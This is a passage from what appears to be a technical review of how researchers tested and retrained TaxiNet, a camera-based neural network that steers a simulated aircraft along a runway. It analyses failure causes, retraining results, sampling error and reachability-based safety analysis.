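Torfah and colleagues later found that tire marks could cause failures. In many of their simulations, the aircraft left the centerline near the markers that indicate 1,000 feet (about 300 m) along the runway, where a long stretch of black skid marks covered the white line and the network gave wrong estimates. The first warning rule could not prevent these failures because it used only the weather, the hour and how the aircraft had started. A second rule also used information about skid marks. It handed control to a simulated human driver after the aircraft had driven over them for 10 time steps, and the driver brought the aircraft back to the center.

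Both results can be correct. Torfah and colleagues suggest that small patches may cause no serious error, or one from which the aircraft soon recovers, while a long region can cause a series of errors that takes the aircraft off the runway. The mark that the 2020 team added with their plugin may have been too small or faint to do this.

The 2020 study found similar performance along the whole runway except at the crossing, so the original network apparently had no comparable trouble at the 300 m point. If both programs measured distance from the same end, the scenery or the network must have differed. The 2020 finding does not show that TaxiNet can handle tire marks in general.

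### Starting angle and distance

Some runs failed at favorable times of day and away from the crossing. Fremont and colleagues traced these failures to other factors, including starting at an extreme angle or far from the centerline. They give no failure rates for these factors, so how much each one contributed is unclear from the published text.

A difficult start can lead to failure for two likely reasons. First, the aircraft has little time to correct its path. At 5 m/s, an aircraft pointing 30 degrees away from the centerline initially moves outward at 2.5 m/s. If it starts 8 m out, it has to stop this movement and return to within 1.5 m of the line by second 10, which leaves little time to recover from even a short run of bad estimates. Second, when the aircraft is far to one side and at a steep angle, the centerline appears in an unusual part of the camera image, where the network may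 have had few training examples. The published results do not separate the two effects.

### Network or controller

All these failures appeared in the complete system, so a poor path could have come from wrong estimates, a controller that responded badly to correct ones, or starting conditions that no controller could handle. In a second experiment, the team determined the cause by removing the network, giving the controller the true cross-track and heading errors from the simulator, and repeating the counterexamples.

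When the controller had the aircraft's correct position, every run satisfied the "eventually" requirement. This was a demanding test, since a failure rate of 45% in 4,000 runs corresponds to about 1,800 counterexamples. The test showed that the controller could reach the line in time even from the difficult starts and that the aircraft could cross the intersection safely. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the network's wrong estimates caused all the failures.

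The team replaced the estimates of heading error and cross-track error at the same time, so the experiment does not show which one was wrong. Replacing them one at a time would have shown whether one of them caused most of the failures.

The result also applies only to Boeing's controller. Under the simple proportional law of the later research versions, an aircraft that started 8 m from the line and pointed 30 degrees outwards would first swing out to about 10.5 m. Even with perfect estimates, it would still be nearly 4 m from the line 10 seconds after starting. With that controller, the steering would have caused some of the failures in the same experiment.

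Passing with true values also doesn't show that the controller can tolerate wrong estimates. A controller that ignored sudden, implausible jumps in the estimates might have prevented some of the failures without any change to the network. Fremont and colleagues chose to improve the network instead.

### Rain, night and other runways

The tests included rain, but the published results do not report its effect. Fremont and colleagues list the time of day, clouds and distance along the runway among the conditions with a large effect, but not rain. Each cloud type that allowed rain should have had about 440 dry runs and 440 rainy ones, so comparing the two groups within each type would have shown the effect of rain under otherwise similar skies.

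All the counterexamples passed once the controller was given true positions, and they almost certainly included many rainy runs. Any harm rain did in the simulator therefore came through the camera image. The tests don't cover rain levels below 25%, which the program skipped.

The program's range of hours did not include night. Daytime results, including any failures in dim light, are a poor guide to performance after dark because runway and landing lights change the scene so much. Chakraborty and Bansal later tested a different network at 9 pm and found failures that did not occur in the morning.

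All the runs took place on one runway, and the tested stretch had a single intersection. Another intersection might have clearer markings, and another runway might have a worn centerline or a different surface. An aircraft taxiing the opposite way would cast its shadow on its other side. The runway's direction and the date determine when the shadow enters the camera's view, so on another runway the shadow could cause failures in the morning.

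## How retraining changed the failure rates

The network's estimates had caused all the failures, so Fremont and colleagues left the controller unchanged and retrained the network. They used the same training settings and number of images as Boeing had used for the original, so a larger training set can't explain the improvement in the three networks they trained from scratch. Those networks differed from the original in the choice of images and in the chance variation between training runs.

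### Training from scratch

For the generic network, the team drew new sets of conditions at random from the Scenic program that had generated the tests. It then set up each scene in X-Plane and captured a single image, which gives more variety than a series of nearly identical images from one run. X-Plane also supplies the aircraft's true position, so nobody had to label the images by hand. The team used the same method to make a validation set, a separate batch of images for checking a network's progress during training.

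The Halton network differs only in that VerifAI chose the scenes by Halton sampling instead of at random. For the intersection-weighted network, the team took more images from the parts of the runway where the earlier networks did badly.

The team also enlarged the training set by 20%, trying three kinds of added images, and trained the finished generic network for another 20 epochs, or passes through the set. These results appear only in Fremont and colleagues' preprint, in an appendix that gives no departure rates.

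| Network | Training images | Met the "eventually" requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's | 55% | 9.1% |
| Generic | Random scenes from the test program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton | Evenly spread scenes from the test program | 83% | 0.6% |
| Intersection-weighted | More scenes near the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |
| Generic, trained further | 20% more random scenes | 85% | Not reported |
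| Generic, trained further | 20% more, from conditions that cross-entropy sampling had linked to failures | 82% | Not reported |
| Generic, trained further | 20% more, from the intersection | 73% | Not reported |

The generic network accounts for 27 of the 31 percentage points of improvement from 55% to 86%. The team trained it without using any of the counterexamples, but it did depend on the test program, which they had written to cover a wide variety of positions and lighting. The analysis of individual failures, which led to the weighted network, added at most the remaining 4 points.

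The departure rate fell by more than half, to 3.9%, with the generic network and then to 0.6% with the Halton network, although the satisfaction rate was almost the same for both. A run that ends 2 m off the line and one that ends in the grass both count as violations, so a network can avoid most of its worst failures with little change in its satisfaction rate.

### Which failures went and which stayed

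After retraining, the network performed evenly from 6 am to 6 pm, both overall and for each cloud type. The original network had failed consistently in the early morning and irregularly on clear afternoons.

The new network was trained on the same number of images with the same settings, and it worked in dim mornings and with the aircraft's shadow, so neither condition had made the runway impossible to read in the images. A likely explanation for the original network's failures is that Boeing's training images contained too few such scenes, but the study does not describe those images.

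The Halton network still tracked badly at the intersection, though its failures were much milder than before. The stretch where the original network did badly, from about 1,350 to 1,500 m, contains 7.5% of the possible starting positions. Even if all of the Halton network's runway departures had begun in that stretch, the aircraft would have left the runway in only about 8% of the runs that started there (0.6% ÷ 7.5%), compared with at least half for the original network.

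Fremont and colleagues don't break the violations down by position, so it is hard to say how much of the Halton network's remaining 17% of violations came from the intersection. If the trouble was confined to the same 150 m, more than half of the violations must have started elsewhere. If it extended from 1,200 to 1,600 m, a fifth of the runway, the intersection could in principle account for all of them.

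### Giving the intersection more images

The method used for the weighted network came from an earlier experiment in *Scenic* on a network that detects cars. That network had trouble when one car partly hid another, so the researchers replaced 250 of its 5,000 training images with images of overlapping cars. Averaged over eight training runs, precision (the share of the network's detections that were correct) rose from 62.8% to 68.9% on overlapping cars and stayed at about 73% on ordinary images.

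For TaxiNet, the change to the Scenic program took only a few lines. Instead of choosing the starting position uniformly, the new program assigned different probabilities to four stretches of the runway:

| Start position along the runway | Original probability | New probability | Images per metre, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–400 m | 0.2 | 0.35 | 1.75 times |
| 400–1,200 m | 0.4 | 0.1 | One quarter |
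| 1,200–1,600 m | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 times |
| 1,600–2,000 m | 0.2 | 0.05 | One quarter |

The range from 1,200 to 1,600 m includes the intersection. The team also emphasised the first 400 m because the Halton network had some difficulty there. Because the training set stayed the same size, the team cut each of the two remaining stretches to a quarter of its former share of images. Together these stretches make up 60% of the runway, but they supplied only 15% of the images. For validation, the team kept the generic network's images, which covered the runway evenly.

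Tracking near the intersection improved markedly. The aircraft now rarely left the runway, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centerline. Over the rest of the runway, the weighted network tracked worse than the generic and Halton networks, as one would expect after such a cut in training images. In the car experiment, the ordinary images had lost only 5% of their share, and the researchers found no decline in performance. Fremont and colleagues suggest that further improvement may require larger training sets, which could cover the intersection thoroughly without taking images from other stretches.

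Retraining raised the satisfaction rate from 83% to 86% even though the network tracked worse on much of the runway. The plots show the median score ρ, which can fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without turning a typical run into a violation. The tests also still started uniformly along the runway, so 40% of them began in the first 400 m or the 400 m around the intersection.

Fremont and colleagues attribute the overall gain to the intersection. If the bad stretch was only 150 m long, it could barely account for that gain. An aircraft that typically strays several metres still violates the 1.5 m requirement, so fewer than half the runs from that stretch can have passed, and the stretch could have added at most about 3.7 points. Even with no losses elsewhere, the 3-point gain would have required nearly all of that. The extra images from the start of the runway probably contributed too, or else the intersection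 affected a longer stretch. Satisfaction rates for each stretch would settle the question.

### Learning where the failures are

The team wrote the weighted program by hand after looking at plots and an airport map, then tested whether VerifAI could find a similar distribution automatically. VerifAI started from the original test program and used cross-entropy sampling to shift the probabilities towards conditions that produced failures. It ran the generic network through about 1,200 tests, or ten hours of simulated taxiing.

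The resulting distribution put about 79% of its weight on starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 m, 16% on 1,200 to 1,400 m and 5% on the first 200 m. All other positions shared about 1%. The plots show the worst tracking in those three ranges, so the search had located the intersection without a map, as well as the start of the runway, the other stretch the team had chosen to emphasise.

The learned distribution puts about 95% of its weight on the 400 m around the intersection, compared with 50% in the handwritten program, and almost none on the middle of the runway. Cross-entropy sampling tends to exaggerate such concentrations, so the 79% is neither the share of all failures that start in that stretch nor the failure rate there.

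The experiment succeeded in finding weak spots. It is less clear whether the learned distribution is also a good source of training images. In their later tutorial slides, Torfah and colleagues write that the team used cross-entropy sampling to learn "good training distributions". The only published result for a network trained on such images is the 82% in the preprint's appendix, lower than the 85% for the same number of random images. Fremont and colleagues report no network trained from scratch on the learned distribution.

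### Counterexample-guided data augmentation

The idea of adding failures to an existing training set comes from *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), and Dreossi and colleagues had built it into VerifAI before the TaxiNet study. Data augmentation ordinarily means enlarging a training set with altered copies of its images, such as cropped, flipped or blurred copies. The 2018 method adds only new images that the network gets wrong, on the reasoning that such an image contains something the network has not yet learned, while it may learn nothing from a copy of a familiar image.

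The researchers tested the method on a car-detection network trained on 1,500 images. A generator pasted one to three cars onto road backgrounds and varied 14 parameters, including the cars' positions and the brightness. On ordinary test images, the network's precision and recall (the share of cars present that it detects) were both above 98%. But the generator also produced many images on which the network did badly. The researchers added 750 of these to the training set, retrained the network and tested it on other images that the original network had got wrong.

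| Added images | Average gain in precision (points) | Average gain in recall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copies of training images | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Counterexamples from random sampling | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| Counterexamples from Halton sampling | 16.1 | 14.6 |
| Counterexamples from cross-entropy sampling | 16.1 | 6.2 |

The figures are averages over five repetitions. Halton sampling did best overall, which the researchers attributed to the greater variety of its images. Cross-entropy sampling, which tends to find counterexamples similar to one another, improved recall by less than half as much. The researchers also looked for patterns among the failures and used those patterns to pick 250 images. Training on these worked about as well as training on 750 counterexamples chosen without using the patterns.

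These gains are impressive, but part of the improvement could have come simply from a larger set of fresh images, because the researchers did not also retrain the network on 750 new ordinary images for comparison. The test images also favoured retraining, because the researchers had chosen them because the original network made mistakes on them. Almost any newly trained network would make somewhat different mistakes and so score better on these images.

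The TaxiNet study compared retraining on counterexamples with retraining on more ordinary scenes, and the ordinary scenes helped more. With 20% more ordinary scenes, the generic network improved from 82% to 85%. With 20% more images from the learned failure distribution, it stayed at 82%, and with images from the intersection, it fell to 73%. Fremont and colleagues concluded that none of the targeted additions worked better than generating a larger training set.

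### Why the added failures may not have helped

Fremont and colleagues do not explain the result. One possible reason is that a counterexample in the car experiment was an image that the network had misinterpreted, while for TaxiNet it was a set of starting conditions for a 30-second run. The camera on an aircraft that starts at 1,350 m may capture clear markings at first, and the aircraft may go wrong many seconds later, so the network may already interpret an image of the starting scene correctly. However, the images from 1,350 to 1,550 m must have included many of the crossing, so this explanation fits the learned failures better than it fits the intersection images.

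Those intersection images may have been partly unlearnable. With the centerline and edge markings hidden, two images taken from positions 2 m apart could look very similar, leaving the network little information for choosing the right estimate. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021) calls a label noisy if the chosen type of model could not predict it even with unlimited training data. *When does loss-based prioritization fail?* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) found that training methods that emphasise the examples with the largest errors do worse when the data are noisy or corrupted. If hidden markings have the same effect as noisy data, more images of the crossing would mostly add noise.

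The weighted network is evidence against a strong version of this idea, because it tracked better at the intersection after training on more images of it. Both the enlarged and weighted training sets drew 25% of their images from the 200 m between 1,350 and 1,550 m. That stretch had supplied 10% of the generic set, and the added images, which all came from it, raised its share to (10 + 20) ÷ 120, or 25%. In the weighted set, it supplied half of the 50% assigned to 1,200–1,600 m. Yet one network met the requirement in 73% of runs and the other in 86%.

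A high share of intersection images therefore can't by itself explain the drop to 73%. The two networks differed in other ways. The team trained the weighted network from scratch, but started the other from a finished network and used the new images only in the last 20 epochs. The weighted network also had extra images from the start of the runway. The team added intersection images to the validation set of the 73% network but validated the weighted network on evenly spread scenes. The study does not say how the team used the validation images. If they used them to choose which version of the network to keep, this would have favoured a version that did well at the intersection at the expense of performance elsewhere.

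Most of the lost runs must have started away from the intersection. The success rate fell by 9 points, but only 7.5% of runs start near the intersection, and the generic network already did badly on those. The network still had as many training images of the rest of the runway as before, but a small, persistent shift in its estimates might be enough to cause such losses. Comparing the average error in the CTE estimates for each stretch before and after the added training would show whether this happened.

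Training on failures has worked better for other systems. In *F4R*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded the conditions under which a robot arm failed at tabletop tasks, rebuilt them in a simulator and trained the robot on variations of them. The retrained robot succeeded in 90% of trials under the failure conditions, compared with 77.5% for a robot trained on broadly varied scenes with the same budget. It also did slightly better under the original conditions. The training data included the original demonstrations, and leaving them out lowered success under the original conditions from 93.75% to 85%.

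Yu and colleagues mainly tested whether the robot still failed in the situations they had trained it on, whereas the TaxiNet percentages cover the whole runway. Eliminating every failure at the intersection would therefore have added only a few points, and a slight loss elsewhere could have cancelled that gain. Fremont and colleagues don't report how the three further-trained networks did at the intersection, so the images may have helped there.

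*GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025), a study of a network that classifies terrain in images of Mars, shows how an average can hide such an effect. It compared retraining on images from a search for failures with retraining on random images. Accuracy was measured from 0 to 1 by how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones. The failure-seeking methods reached medians between 0.49 and 0.53, compared with 0.49 for random images, so the typical prediction was little or no better than with random images. At the 5th percentile, among the worst predictions, accuracy was about 0.20 with the failure-seeking methods and 0.11 with random images.

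For TaxiNet, the equivalent of those worst cases is leaving the runway, and the appendix doesn't report how often that happened. A network that met the requirement in 82% of runs but almost never left the runway might be better than one that met it in 85% of runs but left the runway more often.

The Mars study also included a control that the TaxiNet appendix lacks. Training the network for the same number of extra epochs without any new images raised the median from 0.44 to 0.47. The generic TaxiNet's improvement from 82% to 85% could likewise be partly due to the 20 extra epochs rather than the added images. This does not affect the comparison among the three further-trained networks, because all of them had the same amount of extra training.

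### Which differences exceed sampling error

Each percentage comes from a finite number of random tests, so a repetition with the same network would give a slightly different figure. When two networks each complete n runs and pass in shares p₁ and p₂ of them, the 95% margin for the difference is approximately

1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

For the Halton and weighted networks, with p₁ = 0.83, p₂ = 0.86 and n = 4,000, this gives 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. The observed difference of 3 points is well outside that margin. The other comparisons work out as follows:

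| Comparison | Difference (points) | 95% margin (points) | Larger than sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement met: generic 82%, Halton 83% | 1 | ±1.7 | No |
| Requirement met: Halton 83%, weighted 86% | 3 | ±1.6 | Yes |
| Requirement met: 20% more random scenes 85%, weighted 86% | 1 | ±1.5 | No |
| Requirement met: 20% more random scenes 85%, learned failures 82% | 3 | ±1.6 | Yes |
| Left the runway: generic 3.9%, Halton 0.6% | 3.3 | ±0.6 | Yes |
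| Left the runway: Halton 0.6%, weighted 0.5% | 0.1 | ±0.3 | No |

The weighted network's 86% is thus no clear improvement on the 85% that the team obtained by adding random scenes and training for longer, although the weighted network used a smaller training set. The departure rates of 0.6% and 0.5% correspond to about 24 and 20 runs out of 4,000, and a difference of four runs could easily be due to chance.

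All these margins assume 4,000 runs per network, but Fremont and colleagues report about that many only for the original and generic networks. If they tested the others on 1,000 runs each, the margins would double, and the 3-point difference between the Halton and weighted networks could be due to chance. Rounding adds uncertainty too, since rates reported as 82% and 83% could differ by anything from almost zero to almost 2 points.

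### One training run per method

More test runs reduce the sampling error, but they don't measure how much the results depend on chance during training. A network starts training with random internal values and sees its images in a random order, so two networks trained on identical images come out different. Fremont and colleagues report one network for each method, so the tests can show that their weighted network outperformed their Halton network, but not that weighting the images would usually produce a better network.

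This variation can be large for networks that steer vehicles. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that across twelve training runs of a camera-based driving network, each with a different random seed, success rates on tasks with dynamic objects could differ by up to 42%. That network learned to drive by imitation, and TaxiNet's results may vary much less because its task is simpler. Even so, a variation a tenth as large would exceed the gap between 83% and 86%.

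In the car experiment in *Scenic*, precision on overlapping cars varied by about 6 points either way among the eight training runs without the special images. That variation is as large as the gain from adding the images, so comparing one network trained with them to one trained without them could easily have shown no benefit. *MOVER* (2026), on automated driving, repeats its closed-loop test with three training seeds and warns against interpreting small differences between separately trained models where it has only one seed.

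Random variation in training is unlikely to explain the increase from 55% to 82%, because all three networks trained from scratch on the new images reached at least 82%, as did two of the three that the team trained further. The cause of the difference in departure rates, 3.9% versus 0.6%, is less certain. The difference is far too large to be sampling error, and more even coverage of the conditions could plausibly explain it, but the comparison includes only one generic and one Halton network. Training five of each would show whether the Halton sampler caused the difference.

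### Training and testing on the same kinds of scenes

The team trained the generic and Halton networks on the same ranges of light, weather and position that it used to test them. The weighted network's training data differed only in the mix of starting positions. This overlap gave the networks an advantage in the test, but they could not pass by memorising images, because the individual scenes were new and the aircraft soon moves away from its starting position in a closed-loop run.

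The original network may not have had that advantage. The tests deliberately included harder starts than an aircraft would normally face. If Boeing's training images did not cover such starts, part of the rise from 55% came from matching the training to the test. This is a legitimate way to improve a system if the test program describes the conditions in which the system will operate. The 86% applies to those conditions on that simulated runway. A harder test would have left something out of training, such as one cloud type or a second runway, and measured performance on it.

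### The remaining failures

Fremont and colleagues write that a failure rate of 14% is "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system". Because each run lasts only 30 seconds, the departure rate of 0.5% corresponds to about one departure for every 100 minutes of simulated taxiing from these deliberately difficult starts, compared with about one every five and a half minutes for the original network.

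The researchers proposed a larger training set, a more complex network and further rounds of falsification, debugging and retraining. The improvement to 85% with 20% more random scenes supports using a larger set, though the extra epochs may have contributed. A different network design might help if the existing one is too simple to handle the intersection and the rest of the runway equally well, but the study did not test one.

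The team completed only one round of falsification and retraining, and results from other systems suggest that more rounds can help. The researchers in the 2018 car experiment completed three. Finding enough counterexamples took them about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. The robot arm of Yu and colleagues improved its success rate at stacking bowls from 30% to 80%, 90% and then 95% over three rounds, although with 20 trials per round, the rise from 90% to 95% is one extra success. However, both systems improved in the first round of training on their failures, whereas TaxiNet improved only when the team rebalanced the whole training set and retrained from scratch.

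By 2021 the team had become more cautious about retraining. In their tutorial slides, Torfah and colleagues describe the handling of intersections as improved "but still problematic" and state that retraining cannot eliminate every counterexample. They therefore also use the falsification results to build monitors that watch the system in operation, such as their warning rules for TaxiNet.

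## Failures found by later studies and retraining on them

A random search finds failures only in the runs it tries. Chakraborty and Bansal instead worked backwards from failure to map every dangerous starting state on a stretch of runway at once. They computed a backward reachable tube, the set of starting states from which a system ends up in an unsafe state within a given time. They counted a state as unsafe when the aircraft was at or beyond the runway's side edge, 10 m from the centerline.

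The later studies examined a newer research network instead of Boeing's prototype, with the simple proportional steering law, on a runway at Grant County International Airport.

### Working backwards from the runway edge

Three numbers describe the aircraft's state, and Chakraborty and Bansal divided the range of each into 101 evenly spaced values:

| Quantity | Range | Spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 11 m left to 11 m right of the centerline | 22 cm |
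| Distance along the runway | 100 to 250 m | 1.5 m |
| Heading | 28° left to 28° right | 0.56° |

Together these values form a grid of 101 × 101 × 101, or about 1.03 million, states. For each state, X-Plane rendered the image that the wing camera would capture. The network estimated position and heading from the image, and the computer stored the resulting steering command. Nobody has a formula that gives the camera image for a given state, so the method uses these stored commands instead. The rest of the calculation involves only the commands and the three numbers that define each state, not the images.

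The calculation assigns each starting state a value:

V = min over the run of (10 − |CTE|) = 10 − (greatest distance from the line during the run)

V is the robustness value of the "always" formula from the 2020 study, with 10 m in place of 1.5 m. If V is 3, the aircraft never comes closer than 3 m to the runway edge. If V is zero or negative, the aircraft leaves the runway, and the starting state belongs to the tube.

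A simulation finds V for one start. To find it for all of them, the computer begins at the end of the time allowed, when the aircraft can move no further and V is simply 10 − |CTE|. It then steps back a moment at a time. In simplified form, each step applies this rule to every state:

V(state, now) = the smaller of 10 − |CTE| now and V(next state, a moment later)

The stored steering command determines the next state. The first step back adds to the tube only the states from which the aircraft crosses the edge almost immediately. The next step adds the states that lead to those, and the tube grows inwards from both edges. The actual software solves a continuous version of this rule, known as a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, and estimates what happens between the grid points.

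From some starting states, the aircraft reaches the edge even if the network's estimates are perfect. For example, an aircraft 8 m right of the line and pointing 28 degrees to the right moves outwards at about 2.3 m/s and reaches the edge in about 1.4 seconds, too soon for the proportional law to turn it. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore computed a second tube using the aircraft's true position and heading. States in the first tube but not the second are failures caused by the network. The 2020 team had distinguished the network's failures from the controller's in a similar way, by replaying its counterexamples with true values.

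The tube is approximate because the computer has steering values only at the grid points. A failure confined to a region smaller than the grid spacing could go unnoticed. The grid also covers only 150 m of runway and includes no intersection like the one that caused the worst failures in 2020.

The follow-up studies also used time limits of 8 and 10 seconds, so an aircraft that drifted off the runway after 20 seconds would not count as a failure from its original starting state.

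### A side marking mistaken for the centerline

The tube computed for the morning was unusually large at 110 m along the runway, for aircraft that started on the right and pointed left. Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a run from one of these states and found that a strip marking at the side of the runway was clearly visible in the camera images. The network misidentified the marking as the centerline, so the controller steered towards it and off the runway.

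To check this explanation, they covered the marking in the images with a runway-coloured patch. The aircraft then taxied successfully from the same start. This is good evidence that the marking caused the failure, because nothing else in the scene had changed. The patch removed a single object, so the test was also more specific than the 2020 team's, which switched off all shadows.

At 9 pm, the aircraft completed the run from this start without any patch because the marking was too dark for the network to detect. Chakraborty and Bansal confirmed this by blending the bright morning version of the marking into the night image in varying proportions, keeping the rest of the image unchanged. The error in the estimated position shrank as the marking got dimmer.

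At 190 m, however, the night tube was larger than the morning tube for aircraft that started near the left edge. From one such start, the aircraft tracked the line in the morning but left the runway at night, when the centerline was hard to see. Darkness had helped at a spot only 80 m away on the same runway, so a single failure rate for night would have combined opposite effects.

The tube was symmetrical about the centerline with true positions, but larger on the right with the network's estimates. Chakraborty and Bansal attribute the difference to the camera's position on the right wing. When the aircraft is right of the centerline, less of the runway is in view than when it is on the left, and the estimates are worse. On both sides, the largest errors occurred when the aircraft was near the edge and pointing outwards, because little of the runway was then in view.

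They did not move the camera to test this explanation, but the symmetrical tube rules out the steering law as the cause. Julian and colleagues had suggested studying a second camera on the left wing.

### What the map costs

The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, most of it spent rendering images and running the network. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every grid state would have taken 67.5 days, at 6 seconds per run. They say there are about 100,000 starting points, but that many runs would take only a week. In 67.5 days, one could simulate nearly a million runs, which is close to the number of states in the grid.

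The backward method saves so much time because it renders each image only once. Thousands of simulated runs pass through nearly the same states, and a simulator renders the scene again each time.

However, a tester who only wants to find failures doesn't need a run from every state. Chakraborty and Bansal report that random simulation needed 145 runs on average to produce one failure caused by the side marking, and they cite this as evidence that random search has difficulty with such rare cases. But at 6 seconds per run, 145 runs take about 15 minutes, far less than 6.5 hours.

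The tube shows where such failures lie. Those caused by the marking appear as a bulge at one point along the runway, whereas in a list of random failures they might be hard to notice among the many from aircraft that started too close to the edge. An engineer still has to inspect the images from that point to find the cause, as Chakraborty and Bansal did by hand.

### A learned tube for five runways

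Each quantity added to a grid multiplies the number of points, so the computation required grows quickly. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, by Chakraborty, Bansal and Aryaman Gupta, replaces the grid with a neural network that learns the value function.

This second network takes the aircraft's state, the time of day, the cloud condition and the time remaining, and it outputs V. Training penalizes the network for breaking the backward rule and for outputting a value other than the distance to the edge when no time remains. This requires steering commands from about a million sampled states, but no simulated runs. The team covered morning, evening and night under clear and overcast skies, on runways at Grant County, Atlanta, Eielson in Alaska, Newark and San Francisco. It trained a separate network for each runway because training one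 for all five proved unstable.

The calculation took about 15 hours, compared with an estimated 19 for a grid covering the same six combinations of light and cloud. The team expects a larger saving for systems with more variables, but the learned tube adds another source of error. At Grant County, the tube reproduced the grid's main findings, including the confusing side marking and the larger danger zone on the right.

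### Why shadows and clouds did little harm

The tube was almost the same in the evening as in the morning, even though the aircraft's shadow on the runway was fully visible to the camera in the evening. Overcast skies made little difference either. In the 2020 study, shadows had made the original network perform erratically on clear afternoons, and its results under clouds had depended on the time of day.

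The networks differ, and so does the treatment of the image. Both reachability studies cite *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* for their network, which in turn comes from the earlier work of Julian and colleagues. Before this small network receives an image, a program prepares it as follows:

1. It cuts out the sky and the aircraft's nose.
2. It reduces the rest to a grayscale image of 128 by 256 pixels.
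3. It divides that image into boxes of 16 by 16 pixels and keeps only the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each box.
4. It shifts all the values so that their average is always 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The last step removes the effect of even dimming across the whole scene. The third step keeps many shadows from changing the values of boxes that contain painted lines. For example, if a box contains at least 16 white pixels with a brightness of 0.9 and the rest is pavement at 0.4, its value is 0.9. If a shadow darkens the pavement to 0.2 but misses the paint, the value is still 0.9 before the final shift. A shadow across the paint would lower it.

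Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal attribute the small effect of clouds to the averaging. If Boeing's network used the full colour image, as the version studied by Asaadi and colleagues did, it lacked this protection. The averaging may also have made the side marking more dangerous, because it preserves any bright paint, including paint that isn't part of the centerline.

The training images probably mattered too. The networks that the 2020 team retrained handled the afternoon shadow, so a suitable set of images can be enough for a network to handle it.

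The studies also measured failure differently. An aircraft that settles 4 m from the line violates the 2020 requirement of 1.5 m but never leaves the runway, so the tube does not include it. The 2020 failures came in the early morning and between 2 and 3 pm, while *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023), the forerunner of the 2024 study, used 9 am, 5 pm and 9 pm.

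The hours and the looser criterion cannot fully explain the difference, because the small network also tracked the line closely in the daytime tests by Julian and colleagues, which included the hour from 2 to 3 pm. Those tests were easier than the 2020 tests, but they still suggest that the small network was less sensitive to shadows. Running Boeing's original network with the same image preparation would show how much of the difference comes from that step.

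### Adaptive stress testing

Before the reachability studies, Julian and colleagues searched for weaknesses in the small network by disturbing its input images. Their method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail, treating small disturbances as more likely than large ones.

The camera supplied one image per second, which was reduced to 128 pixels. Choosing a change for every pixel in every image would have made the search enormous, so Julian and colleagues used Marabou, a tool for analysing neural networks, to work out which small changes would push the steering furthest to the left or right. The search then only had to choose the direction and the maximum change per pixel. It built a tree of possible sequences, as some game-playing programs do with moves, and extended the promising ones.

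The search found no failure when each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by at most 0.027. With a limit of 0.028, it found disturbances that drove the aircraft off the runway in 26 seconds, and with a limit of 0.04, in 11 seconds. Random disturbances had much less effect. Julian and colleagues tried 5,000 of them at every step, with a limit of 0.035, and used the most harmful one, but the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m.

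At that limit, constantly pushing the steering to the left did not cause a failure either. The search caused one by turning the aircraft right and then sharply left. In a longer sequence, it made the aircraft swing back and forth across the centerline until the aircraft left the runway. Testing single images could not have revealed these failures, because they depended on timing.

The disturbances are artificial, since no weather changes 128 pixels in such a coordinated way every second, but they pointed to physical weak spots. The disturbed images had darker runway edge lines, which suggests that the network relied on those lines to find the aircraft's position. The steering was also easier to disturb when the aircraft crossed the centerline in the gap between two painted dashes. To check this, Julian and colleagues replayed the disturbances from different points along the runway, and only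 the aircraft that crossed in a gap reached the runway's edge.

Random noise can still make the controller fail a stricter tracking requirement. *SAVER* (2024) started the aircraft 5 m off the line, pointing 10 degrees away from the runway's direction, and added random noise to every pixel of the reduced image. The aircraft had to be within 1 m of the line after 100 m of taxiing, with at least 90% likelihood, and the controller did not meet this requirement. With correct estimates, the proportional law would have brought the aircraft to within about 10 cm of the line.

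### Retraining on the failures

The tube identifies starting states from which the aircraft leaves the runway, and a simulator can render an image from any of these states and label it with the true position. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal retrained the network on such images.

The researchers took images from the dangerous states at Grant County, in clear conditions in the morning and at night, and added them to the public dataset originally used to train the network. They included extra copies of the failure images to give them enough weight, then continued training the existing network with the same settings. One round of retraining reduced the volume of the tube by 20%. On 125 random runs at a runway in Atlanta, which had supplied none of the new images, the average error in the network's estimates fell by 10%.

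The improvement was uneven, and in Atlanta the retrained network was safer from some starting states but less safe from others. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal attribute the losses to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples makes a network lose some of what it had learned. They kept the original images in the training set to limit the forgetting, but this did not prevent it entirely.

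Some aircraft also still left the runway in Atlanta where another runway joined from the right, a scene that did not appear in the Grant County images. Boeing's original network and its retrained versions had also struggled where another runway crossed. A network that relies on painted lines has difficulty where a second set of lines begins, and retraining on images of failures elsewhere is unlikely to fix this.

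The result is more encouraging than the 2020 team's attempts to train a finished network further on failures, which worked no better than adding ordinary scenes. One possible reason is that the 2020 images showed only the starting scenes. The tube also contains the later states of a failing run, up to the runway edge, so the new images also covered the situations in which the network was making its mistakes.

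That explanation is untested, because Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal report no comparison with a network trained for longer on the same number of ordinary images. The extra training alone may have produced part of the gain. The volume of the tube is also a different measure of success from the 2020 percentages, which are based on random runs. It gives equal weight to every state in the range, including starts near the edge that an aircraft would seldom face, so a 20% smaller tube does not mean 20% fewer failures in service.

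### A detector that warns of failure

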